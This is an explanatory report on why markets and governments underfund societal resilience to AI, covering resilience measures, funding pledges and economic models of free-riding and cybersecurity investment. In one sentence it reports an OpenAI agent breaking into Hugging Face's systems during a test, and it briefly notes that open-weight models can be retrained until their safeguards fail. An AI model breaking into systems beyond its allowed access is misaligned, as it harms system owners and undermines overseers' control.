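# Why markets and governments underprovide societal resilience to AI

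## What societal resilience to AI means and how much is spent on it

Societal resilience to artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks and harms that AI causes or makes easier. Those systems include hospitals, power grids, banks, public health agencies and the software they run on. The harms range from cheap cyberattacks and fraud with faked voices to pathogens engineered with AI's help.

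The definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn that the benefits of resilience are spread widely, so the people and organisations who could pay for it may invest too little.

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures into four types. Resistance measures, taken before a shock, make it less likely or less severe. Absorption measures keep essential services running during the shock, recovery measures restore normal service afterwards, and adaptation measures change the system so that the next shock does less damage.

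| | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks | Fraud and fake media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login | Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Lessons in what AI-made content can and cannot do |
| Absorb | Networks in separate segments, so that staff can isolate infected machines | Early detection networks and contact tracing | Software that spots and labels fake content as it appears |
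| Recover | Offline backups, which let a victim rebuild without paying a ransom | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Notices that tell customers and the press what was fake |
| Adapt | Incident reports that feed into better defences | Stronger international biosecurity rules | Legal liability for people who make or spread undisclosed fakes |

Most of these measures are older than modern AI, and they often serve several functions each. A weakness in one system can undo good preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

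Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, divide the subject differently so that they can measure it country by country. They separate a society's vulnerability (such as how heavily it relies on digital services or how healthy its people are) from its coping capacity, the resources it can call on right after a shock, and its adaptive capacity, the policies that reshape its risks over years. They note that coping and adapting can conflict. A hospital that recovers from a cyberattack by restoring its old software from a backup has coped well, but it has also restored the flaw that let the attacker in. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is funding an adaptive response to that problem, a project to translate old C code into Rust, a programming language that rules out a large class of such flaws.

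### Resilience and safer models

Most AI safety work focuses on the model itself. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release and monitor how people use it. Resilience work builds defenses outside the model, in the expectation that some of those safeguards will fail. For example, a company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous order regardless of which AI model helped design the sequence, or whether any did.

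OpenAI co-founder Zaremba discusses resilience in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Zaremba recalls that the company's early team thought that how AI turned out would depend mainly on alignment, the technical problem of getting a model to do what people intend. Zaremba now treats alignment as one part of a larger job that also needs independent research, public infrastructure and coordination across industries.

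Openly released models are the clearest reason for the change of view. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot take it back. Users can then retrain the model on harmful examples until its safeguards stop working. Developers have partial remedies. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can prevent such tampering ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. In 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly a year. A laboratory that keeps tight control of a dangerous new capability therefore gives everyone else a limited time to build resilience. Gandhi and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Bernardi and co-authors, similarly argue that a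 strategy of only modifying the models becomes less effective as training gets cheaper and more people deploy powerful systems without safeguards.

Fast adoption of AI can cause harm even when nobody intends it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident". In a complex system whose parts depend tightly on one another, small failures combine in ways that no designer foresaw, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents, which act on their own and at machine speed, to make such accidents common. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by Jackson, almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. Developers have accidents too. In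 July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026).

### What it means to spend too little

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. For example, when a network detects a new pathogen early, its warning protects towns that didn't fund the network as well as those that did, and any number of towns can use it. Some resilience measures are not public goods. A firm that keeps offline backups gets most of the benefit itself, so it has an ordinary business reason to buy them.

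Even then, some of the benefit usually goes to others. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. If a firm secures its email accounts, criminals cannot use them to trick its suppliers, and the suppliers gain without paying. Externalities can also be harmful. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks their systems create, so developers have limited reason to pay for protection against the rest.

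Free-riding means leaving others to pay for a shared benefit that one will enjoy anyway. It need not involve bad faith, and economists have formally modeled when it happens and how much harm it does. Suppose that extending a pathogen-warning network would cost $1 million and save each of 1,000 hospitals $3,000 in expected losses, or $3 million in total. No single hospital will spend $1 million to save $3,000, and each does best if the others pay. The network may therefore never be extended, even though every hospital would be better off if each paid $1,000.

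Underprovision is the general name for this result: a level of spending at which one more dollar would yield more than a dollar of benefit to society as a whole. If that dollar is worth b₁ to the first person affected, b₂ to the second, and so on, society underprovides the good when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > 1.

A person acting alone considers only their own benefit, b, which may be a tiny fraction of a cent. Health charities can face the same problem outside AI. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) observe in *Public Data for Health* that some scientific datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them.

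Whether a society underprovides a defence depends on what the next dollar would achieve, and the average benefit of past dollars can be a poor guide to that. The first stockpile of a vaccine may save thousands of lives, while the tenth may expire unused. To show that a society underprovides a defence, one needs to know how likely the harm is, how much it would cost and how much extra spending would reduce the risk. A small error in the last estimate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a harm would cost $50 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A programme that costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.9% saves $50 million a year on average. If it cuts the chance only to 0.99%, it saves $5 million a year, which is less than it costs. A decade without the harm would be too little evidence to tell which effect the programme had.

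Private motives may produce more resilience than this account implies. Jackson argues that firms and countries compete on the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse, so a latecomer with good defences could overtake an early adopter without them. If so, firms and countries will fund some resilience out of self-interest, but they will fund what protects themselves and ignore the benefits to neighbours, customers and other countries.

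### The money so far

The largest sum by a wide margin is a $25 billion pledge made in October 2025 by the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company that makes ChatGPT. The pledge covers life sciences and curing diseases as well as AI resilience, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that it came without a time frame.

The other commitments Bengio and colleagues list are far smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to safeguard societal systems. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund. OpenAI committed $50 million to causes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity, and Anthropic put $10 million into research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and the backers of Stargate,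 OpenAI's infrastructure project, pledged $500 billion over four years.

Excluding the Foundation's pledge, the resilience commitments total roughly $67 million, or 0.2% of that one year's private investment, but including the whole pledge raises the share to about 74%. Because one entry changes the result so much, the comparison is of little use until it is clear how much of the pledge is for resilience and how quickly the money is being paid out.

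The money went out slowly at first. OpenAI's nonprofit listed about $7.6 million of grants in its tax filing for 2024. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to a New York Times report on the latest filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of the 2025 money seems to have been a single round of $40.5 million for 208 community organisations. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes these grants as help to strengthen local communities and widen the opportunities of AI. That leaves very little of the 2025 total for defence against AI harms.

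The Foundation's grantmaking sped up in 2026. In the eight months to early December it approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars across all its causes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Other figures for the year include an announced $100 million for life sciences in April, more than $125 million for health datasets in September and, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), $50 million for 163 community nonprofits in October. For resilience, Zaremba's figure is that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants around the middle of the year, about half of one percent of the $25 billion. This overstates funding for resilience in the sense used here, since one of the programme's four areas is the safety of the models themselves. The published totals do not show how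 much of the resilience money has reached the people who will spend it.

OpenAI the company separately committed $1 billion in September 2026 to the cyberdefence of essential services, starting in the United States. The Straits Times reported that the commitment consists of AI tools, training and technical aid. Its value depends on how one prices access to OpenAI's own products, and a water utility that mainly lacks staff to install patches may benefit less than the $1 billion figure suggests.

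Much of the known funding traces back to one AI developer. The Foundation's assets, about $167 billion at the end of 2025, consist almost entirely of OpenAI shares and rights to more shares. An AI disaster that lowered OpenAI's value could shrink the largest resilience fund just when more money was needed.

The small ratio of resilience money to AI investment does not by itself show a shortfall. AI investment pays for chips, data centres and products, and the right amount of protection has no fixed relation to that total. Cities spend much less on fire hydrants than on buildings, but that doesn't show whether they need more hydrants. Some of the best defences may be cheap. The tally also leaves out most of the spending that protects people from AI harms, because nobody labels it that way. A bank that hires fraud investigators to deal with cloned voices is paying for resilience to AI, and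 so is a health ministry that restocks antibiotics. Many of the indicators that Gandhi and colleagues propose, from emergency health plans to the supply of security professionals, measure things that ordinary budgets like these pay for. A high ratio would not prove that protection was adequate either, because the money could be going to the wrong things.

AI-specific work that no single buyer has reason to fund, such as research on which defences hold up, has so far received little money relative to the size of the AI industry. This suggests that cheap and useful projects of this kind probably remain, but confirming it would take evidence of what the projects achieve.

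### Little is known about what works

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well most resilience measures work against AI harms. Organisations have long practice in responding to cyber incidents, while software for detecting AI-made content is still at an early stage. Studies of disaster risk, climate and health give reason for optimism because they suggest that preparation reduces vulnerability and speeds recovery. But those studies did not test the measures against an adversary with cheap AI, and what works in one language, region or income group may not work in another.

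Some spending could make things worse. An AI tool that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Google's Big Sleep agent helped to foil an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025, but a criminal with a similar tool could find the same flaw and exploit it. According to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, attackers already have the advantage in biology, and AI may widen it. The benefit of spending another dollar on this kind of defence depends on who gets hold of the results.

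Measuring a whole country's preparedness is no easier, as Gandhi and colleagues found when they tried their framework on Australia with public data. For biological risks they could use the Global Health Security Index, which publishes its component scores. They found no comparable index for cybersecurity, and much of the other data was out of date. They still identified specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases of chemical and biological materials, and the government's own cybersecurity practice. But they could not say whether Australia was prepared enough, because they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no scores from other countries for comparison.

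## Why people and firms free-ride on shared defences

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out the standard rule for how much of a public good to buy. Underprovision ends when the marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each person) add up to the marginal cost of that unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Suppose a pathogen-detection network costs $20 million and is worth $1 million to each of 50 cities. The cities would gain $50 million together, but no city will build it alone. Samuelson's rule also shows how much the cities should build if they share the cost. They should add a faster laboratory for another $5 million if it is worth $150,000 to each city, or $7.5 million in total, but not if it is worth only $80,000 to each, or $4 million in total.

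Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, limits the rule to goods funded by taxes that do not distort people's choices. If every tax dollar did 30 cents of extra damage by discouraging work or investment, the laboratory would cost $6.5 million in total, and at $150,000 per city it would still pass. At 60 cents it would fail, although the network itself would pass easily. A planner also has to find out what the network is worth to each city. Cities have reason to understate that value if their bills rise with the value they report, and to exaggerate it if they expect others to pay.

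### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In the network example, any city's money is as useful as any other's, but many defences work differently. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the amount of free-riding depends on how individual efforts combine, and Varian extended the analysis to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Varian illustrates this with a walled city. Protection depends on total effort if the builders' work adds up to one even wall, on the weakest link if the wall is only as good as its lowest stretch, and on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

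Searching open-source code for flaws is roughly a total-effort good, and so is testing wastewater for new pathogens, since each searcher or sampling site adds something. Let P(x) be the probability that the system holds when everyone's combined effort is x, and P′(x) the extra probability from one more unit of effort. A member who gains v if the system holds, and pays c per unit of effort, stops when

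vP′(x) = c.

The group as a whole should continue until

(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)P′(x) = c,

where c is now the cost to the cheapest member. Because each extra unit helps less than the one before, this calls for more effort. In Varian's model the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others do none. Adding identical members leaves total effort unchanged while the right amount keeps rising. The remedy is to share the bill, through a tax or a subsidy, and to give the work to whoever can do it most cheaply. That may not be the member who cares most.

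Screening DNA orders is closer to a weakest-link good, because someone who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one supplier that doesn't check. A member that does too little for such a defence lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. Varian therefore finds that identical members, however many there are, don't provide too little, as long as they settle on the best of several stable outcomes.

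Members of a network underinvest in shared security when their costs differ. Suppose three equally exposed hospitals share a network, and a unit of security costs the first $1,000, the second $2,000 and the third $6,000. The third hospital stops early, and the others gain nothing by going further because the least protected hospital determines the security of all three. They all end up with the level that would be right if a unit cost each of them $6,000, although the average cost is $3,000. Larger networks tend to be less well protected because they are more likely to include a member with very high costs. Giving more money to the two hospitals with lower costs would achieve nothing. A minimum standard would help, but the third hospital would lose money by meeting it, so the others have a reason to contribute to its costs.

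Total-effort and weakest-link goods also call for different liability rules. Under strict liability, the party responsible for a failure compensates the others in full. That can work when one party can do the whole job. But full compensation leaves the others with no reason to take care, and a weakest-link system needs care from everyone. Varian shows that a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if its care fell below a set standard, gives each party a reason to meet the standard if the others do.

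Vaccine designs and patches for widely used software are best-shot goods. Once one team has produced a good version, everyone can use it, and the second-best version adds little. It therefore makes sense to pay the most capable teams and share what they produce. Backing several teams can be worthwhile in case some fail, but if 50 cities each ran their own vaccine programme, they would waste most of their money.

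A US government plan from September 2026 fits the best-shot case. O'Neill and Eastland (2026), in *White House Weighs Incubator for Cyber Research, Startups*, report that the Office of the National Cyber Director was drafting an executive order for an incubator that would pay for cybersecurity research, attract venture capital and spin out new companies. DARPA and the CIA-financed venture fund In-Q-Tel already back early-stage technology, but the United States has no such programme specifically for cyber. The new companies would build tools for the government, so the public benefit would depend on whether others, such as small hospitals, could use them too.

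Even a free tool protects only the people who install it. One engineer can write a patch for everyone, but every hospital on a shared network has to apply it, so a best-shot problem becomes a weakest-link problem once the patch is released. Applying patches depends more on trained staff than on new inventions. The draft order would also merge existing government training schemes into a cybersecurity academy. In *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a plan to extend a cybersecurity pilot beyond the water sector.

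### When one firm's security depends on another's

When firms are connected, one firm's carelessness can weaken another's incentive to be careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens all its own passengers' bags can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988.

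Now suppose two firms with linked computer systems take the airlines' place. Each can pay c for security that stops every direct attack. Without it, a direct attack succeeds with probability p and costs the firm L. If the other firm has no security, an attacker can also get in through that firm's systems with probability q, whether or not the first firm has security. A firm can lose L only once.

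If the other firm invests, the choice is between paying c and facing an expected loss of pL, so investing pays when c < pL. If the other firm does not invest, a firm that invests still faces the indirect attack, so its expected cost is c + qL. A firm that doesn't invest faces pL + (1 − p)qL. Investing is cheaper when

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL,

which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. Security is worth less next to a careless neighbour, because the loss may happen anyway.

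With p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and L = $1 million, the two limits are $200,000 and $140,000. If security costs $160,000, it falls between them, and the expected costs are:

| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A invests** | A: $160,000; B: $160,000 | A: $460,000; B: $200,000 |
| **Firm A does not invest** | A: $200,000; B: $460,000 | A: $440,000; B: $440,000 |

If both firms invest, neither gains by stopping. If neither invests, a firm that starts alone raises its expected cost from $440,000 to $460,000. Both outcomes are therefore stable, but each firm's expected cost is $280,000 higher when neither invests.

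Economists call this a coordination problem, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. If security cost $250,000, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer $250,000 to $440,000, but each would refuse to invest even if the other already had. At $160,000, a credible promise from one firm is enough to persuade the other to invest. A fine of slightly more than $20,000 for not investing would also be enough, and neither firm would ever have to pay it. In larger groups, a regulator may need to persuade only some of the firms. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) characterises the smallest coalition whose investment leads everyone else to invest, and shows that it is also the cheapest one to use.

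The incentive problem worsens as a computer network grows, because a virus on one machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb in a suitcase destroys only one aircraft. In Kunreuther and Heal's network model, an unprotected firm can catch a virus directly, with probability p, or from any one unprotected neighbour, with probability q. A machine has to catch a virus before it can pass it on, so q cannot exceed p. If p is 20% and q is 10%, a firm with nine unprotected neighbours will pay at most about $77,000 to avoid a direct loss of $1 million, and a firm with 49 will pay at most about $1,100. With vaccination, by contrast, each remaining person gains less as more people get vaccinated, so some will free-ride even when most do not.

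Kunreuther and Heal derive their results algebraically, holding the risks p and q fixed, but real attackers choose their targets. Visible defences may divert attackers to a firm's neighbours, in which case the firm's spending harms others and it may spend too much. The model fits best where attacks spread indiscriminately or where attackers use one firm to reach another, as when they break into a software supplier to reach its customers.

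### Cooperation when the danger point is uncertain

The two firms know the odds they face. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when a group doesn't know how much protection it needs. They had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

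Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For the rest, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range centred on 150 after everyone had contributed. Players first announced non-binding pledges to their whole group and then contributed once.

In this game, an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, and the pool is already within that range, one more chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. The purchase is in the buyer's own interest only if 15/R is at least 0.95, so theory predicts that cooperation will collapse once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

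| Threshold | Results for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it; six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group lowered the risk by 7%; the others did not lower it | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where theory predicted, between threshold ranges of 10 and 20 chips, though contributions did not fall to zero. With the widest range, most players gave either nothing or ten chips, the number of cheap chips. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this line of experiments and reports more cooperation with an uncertain threshold than with none. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg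 (2012) describe an earlier experiment in which uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation.

Nobody knows how much security would keep a country's hospitals running against attackers with good AI tools, and the amount needed rises as attackers improve. The experiments suggest that research into how much defence is enough may do more for cooperation than vivid warnings about how bad an AI disaster would be. But they apply only loosely to AI, since many AI harms, such as fraud, grow gradually and have no sharp threshold. The students in the experiments also played a single round and could not punish free riders, whereas governments and large firms deal with one another for years and can.

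### Diffuse benefits and concentrated costs

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often fail to get what their members want. Suppose a security rule would cost five AI developers $20 million each and save 100 million people $3 each. The rule would save $300 million in total and cost $100 million. But each developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists to avoid the $20 million cost, while each beneficiary would have little reason to spend an afternoon campaigning to save $3. The beneficiaries therefore free-ride on the political work of demanding the defence as well as on the defence itself.

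The same logic can lead to too much spending when many people share the cost and only a few benefit. If a security programme costs each taxpayer $3, the few contractors who build it have the strongest reason to lobby. Olson's argument therefore implies a shortfall mainly for measures whose costs fall on a few organised firms.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their published safety policies concentrate on prevention, through tests and limits on release, and give little attention to how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed. A developer keeps the gains from speed and market share but shares the benefits of preparation with everyone. A firm that prepares properly may have to slow its releases or keep staff on standby.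 If it publishes a commitment to act at a certain point, it also gives up useful ambiguity and weakens its position with regulators and competitors. Such a commitment is hard to get right, because false alarms damage the firm's credibility and missed warnings let harm build up.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that state what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and update the library after drills and real incidents. A firm with a good plan could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a firm that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit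 a bond.

A registry should work well for coordination problems like the one in the table of two firms, where each will act if it trusts the other to. In Varian's analysis, members of a weakest-link group reach the best stable outcome when they move in turn and can see one another's choices. In a total-effort group, visibility can backfire, because a member who moves first can commit to doing nothing and leave the work to the rest. The threshold experiment had something close to a registry without bonds, since players saw each other's pledges. Almost all kept their pledges when it was in their interest, but only 18% did when it clearly was not. The bonds therefore matter more than Mengesha implies by suggesting that transparency may be enough.

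Mengesha recognises that firms may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that the authority may mistake a full registry for readiness. The paper gives reasons to expect a shortfall but does not estimate its size. It also cites the threshold experiments as evidence that uncertainty about a catastrophe's consequences ends cooperation, but in those experiments only uncertainty about where the threshold lies had that effect.

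### Private solutions

Free-riding forgoes gains that everyone could share, so people have a reason to overcome it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if the parties can bargain easily and their rights are clear, they will reach an efficient deal without a government imposing one. If all 50 cities signed a contract to pay $400,000 each, every city would come out $600,000 ahead. But any 21 cities could pay for the whole network and still gain, so each city has a reason to wait for others to pay. A contract that takes effect only if all 50 sign removes that reason to wait, but it also gives each city a veto, which it can use to demand a discount.

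Bargaining works best among a few parties who know one another. A bank can write security requirements into its contract with a software supplier, and the two firms in Kunreuther and Heal's game could easily negotiate a solution. Bargaining works badly for the millions of people whom a pandemic or a wave of fraud would hurt, most of whom can't know in advance that they will be victims. Proving who caused a loss is also expensive. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators of the Pan Am bombing needed many months of forensic work to trace the suitcase. A clear right to compensation is worth little to someone who cannot show whose negligence let the attacker in.

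Clubs offer another way to limit free-riding. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues distinguish public goods from club goods, such as satellite networks, which many people can share but whose owners can exclude those who don't pay. A security firm can similarly sell threat warnings only to subscribers. Clubs can also enforce standards. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. Barrett and Dannenberg credit trade restrictions for the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Payment networks could likewise exclude banks that do little to stop fraud.

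However, excluding non-members wastes benefits that a club could provide at almost no cost, such as warning one more hospital about an attack. It may also hurt members, because an outbreak that starts in a city outside a pathogen-detection club can still spread to the cities inside. Clubs suit defences where members can cut off contact with outsiders, which is possible for payments but much harder for infectious disease.

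Sometimes one member of a group gains enough from a shared defence to pay for all of it. Olson called such a group "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states could play this role in AI safety. If one of the 50 cities stood to gain $25 million from the detection network, it would build the network alone and the others would benefit too. Large software companies already fix flaws in shared code for similar reasons. But a large actor pays only for improvements that are worth the cost to itself. If the faster laboratory were worth $3 million to the big city and $4 million to the others combined, nobody would pay $5 million for it, even though it would be worth $7 million in total. A large actor also can't fix a weakest link by strengthening itself, so it has to pay for improvements at other organisations or force them to improve.

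Philanthropists don't need to gain anything themselves, so they are well suited to funding best-shot goods. One grant to the right laboratory can produce a vaccine design for the whole world. They are less suited to maintaining security at thousands of small organisations year after year. Their gifts can also displace other money. In Varian's total-effort model, a contributor cuts its own effort by one unit for each unit someone else adds, so a donation raises total protection only after it exceeds what the main contributor would have done anyway. Real displacement is probably smaller, given that Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed more than self-interest predicts. A donor such as the OpenAI Foundation can avoid displacement by choosing projects that no city, firm or government would have paid for, but those projects depend on the donor's continued support.

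## How cheaper attacks change what a firm should spend on security

AI makes attacks cheaper, so for the same money an attacker can search more code for flaws, write more convincing messages and try more targets. A firm that considers only its own interests will usually respond by spending more on security, but it may still end up less safe than before. The gap between what it spends and what would be best for society may also grow.

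### The Gordon-Loeb model

Most economic work on this question starts from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. A firm holds valuable information, such as a customer database. The database's vulnerability, v, is the chance of a breach with the firm's present defences. A breach would cost the firm L, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z more on security, the chance of a breach falls to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces this chance by less than the one before, and that spending can bring it close to zero but never to zero.

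The firm wants the lowest total of spending and remaining expected loss, z + S(z, v)L. It should stop when

−S′(z, v)L = 1,

where −S′ is the fall in breach probability from one more dollar. At that point the last dollar saves exactly a dollar of expected loss. Some later versions, such as the one by Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, split the risk into the chance that anyone attacks and the chance that an attack succeeds. Cheaper attacks can raise both.

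The model's best-known result is a ceiling on how much a firm should spend. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), in which α measures how productive security spending is. For both, the best z is never more than vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the ceiling holds whenever S is log-convex, meaning that the percentage of the remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never increases. That condition roughly holds when a firm chooses among independent protections and buys the best value first.

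To prove the bound, let u be the best spending z divided by the expected loss that remains afterwards, SL, so that z = uSL. At the optimum, the last dollar removes a fraction 1/(SL) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so spending z cuts the breach probability from v to at most ve^(−u). Therefore z is at most vL × ue^(−u). Since ue^(−u) never exceeds 1/e, z is at most vL/e.

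The ceiling fails when a firm can pay to eliminate a risk entirely. Suppose that replacing an old payment system costs $1.9 million and removes a risk with an expected loss of $2 million, and that replacing half of it removes half the risk. The firm should replace all of it, spending 95% of the expected loss. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed similar functions relating security spending to risk. Some satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions and make it optimal to spend close to 50% of the expected loss. When Willemson dropped one technical condition on the functions' smoothness, the figure came arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken had already exceeded the ceiling with functions in which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more, as when a monitoring system is useless until a firm has staff to watch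 it.

Even where the ceiling holds, it isn't a target. The best amount is often far below it.

### A worked example

Take a firm that would lose $10 million in a breach, with S = v/(αz + 1) and α = 0.00001. With that α, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach. The stopping condition becomes

αz + 1 = √(vαL).

Now suppose that cheaper attacks raise v from 20% to 60%, and that a breach does another $10 million of harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data the attacker sells. A planner who counted everyone's losses would replace L with $20 million. Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors extended the model to externalities in this way in 2015.

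| | v = 20% | v = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's expected loss before spending | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Best spending for the firm | $347,000 | $675,000 |
| Breach probability that remains | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| Best spending for society | $532,000 | $995,000 |
| Breach probability that would remain | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Gap between the two spending levels | $185,000 | $321,000 |

The firm nearly doubles its security budget, but its breach probability still rises from 4.5% to 7.7%. Accepting the higher risk makes financial sense for the firm, because getting back to 4.5% would require spending over $1.2 million, and the last of those dollars would each save it much less than a dollar.

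The firm spends too little on security in both columns. At the point where it stops, one more dollar would save the firm a dollar and save outsiders another. In this example, the higher vulnerability from cheaper attacks widens the shortfall by $136,000, even though the firm is no more selfish than before. The resulting waste (the avoidable losses, less the cost of avoiding them) grows from about $77,000 to $133,000. As a share of what the firm spends, though, the shortfall shrinks slightly, from 53% to 48%.

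This example uses round numbers and a convenient function for illustration, but its general direction has wider support. The US Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead rational private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity. The gap also depends on how much of the outside harm the firm already pays for through lawsuits and lost customers, and there is no gap if it pays for all of it.

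With Gordon and Loeb's other function, S = v^(αz + 1), a firm may respond to cheaper attacks by spending nothing on security. Lelarge explains that under this function, protecting a very vulnerable system becomes so expensive that the firm does best to spend nothing. With the same L and α as before, the firm should spend about $3.6 million when v is 97% and nothing when v is 99%. A real firm in that position would probably take the system offline or move the data elsewhere, but the model leaves out those options.

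AI can also make defence cheaper. If it raised α tenfold while v stayed at 20%, the firm's best level of spending would fall from $347,000 to $131,000 and its breach probability from 4.5% to 1.4%. A firm may therefore cut its security budget without neglecting security. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model over several periods and also allows for a new technology that lowers the best level of spending.

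### When attackers count their costs

In the Gordon-Loeb model attackers behave like the weather. Real attackers compare what an attack costs with what it earns, and they can try again after a failure. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add such an attacker to the model. The firm moves first and sets its defences. The attacker then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and the attacker gains G if at least one succeeds. No attempt is worth making when

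s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G),

which is close to c/G when attempts are cheap relative to the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that gets the firm down to this level the price of deterrence. On the way there, better defences at first make the attacker try harder, because more attempts are needed for a good chance of success. Later the attacker tries less, and finally not at all.

Suppose the firm in the worked example faces an attacker who stands to gain $1 million, and each attempt succeeds 20% of the time under present defences. If an attempt costs $10,000, the firm has to bring the success rate down to about 1% to make attacking unprofitable, which costs $1.9 million. This is worth paying because otherwise the attacker will almost certainly get in and cost the firm $10 million. It is more than five times what the simple model recommends. Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of spending is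 generally well above Gordon and Loeb's answer once the attacker responds.

If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $1,000, the firm must reduce the success rate to 0.1% to deter attackers. That raises the cost of deterrence to $19.9 million, twice the cost of a breach. Spending less helps little, because the attacker compensates by making more attempts. Spending $347,000 would lower the chance of a breach only from 99.6% to 97.8%. On these numbers, the firm should buy full deterrence when an attempt costs more than about $2,000, and nothing below that. Ebel and Mitra find similar jumps in the best decision as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

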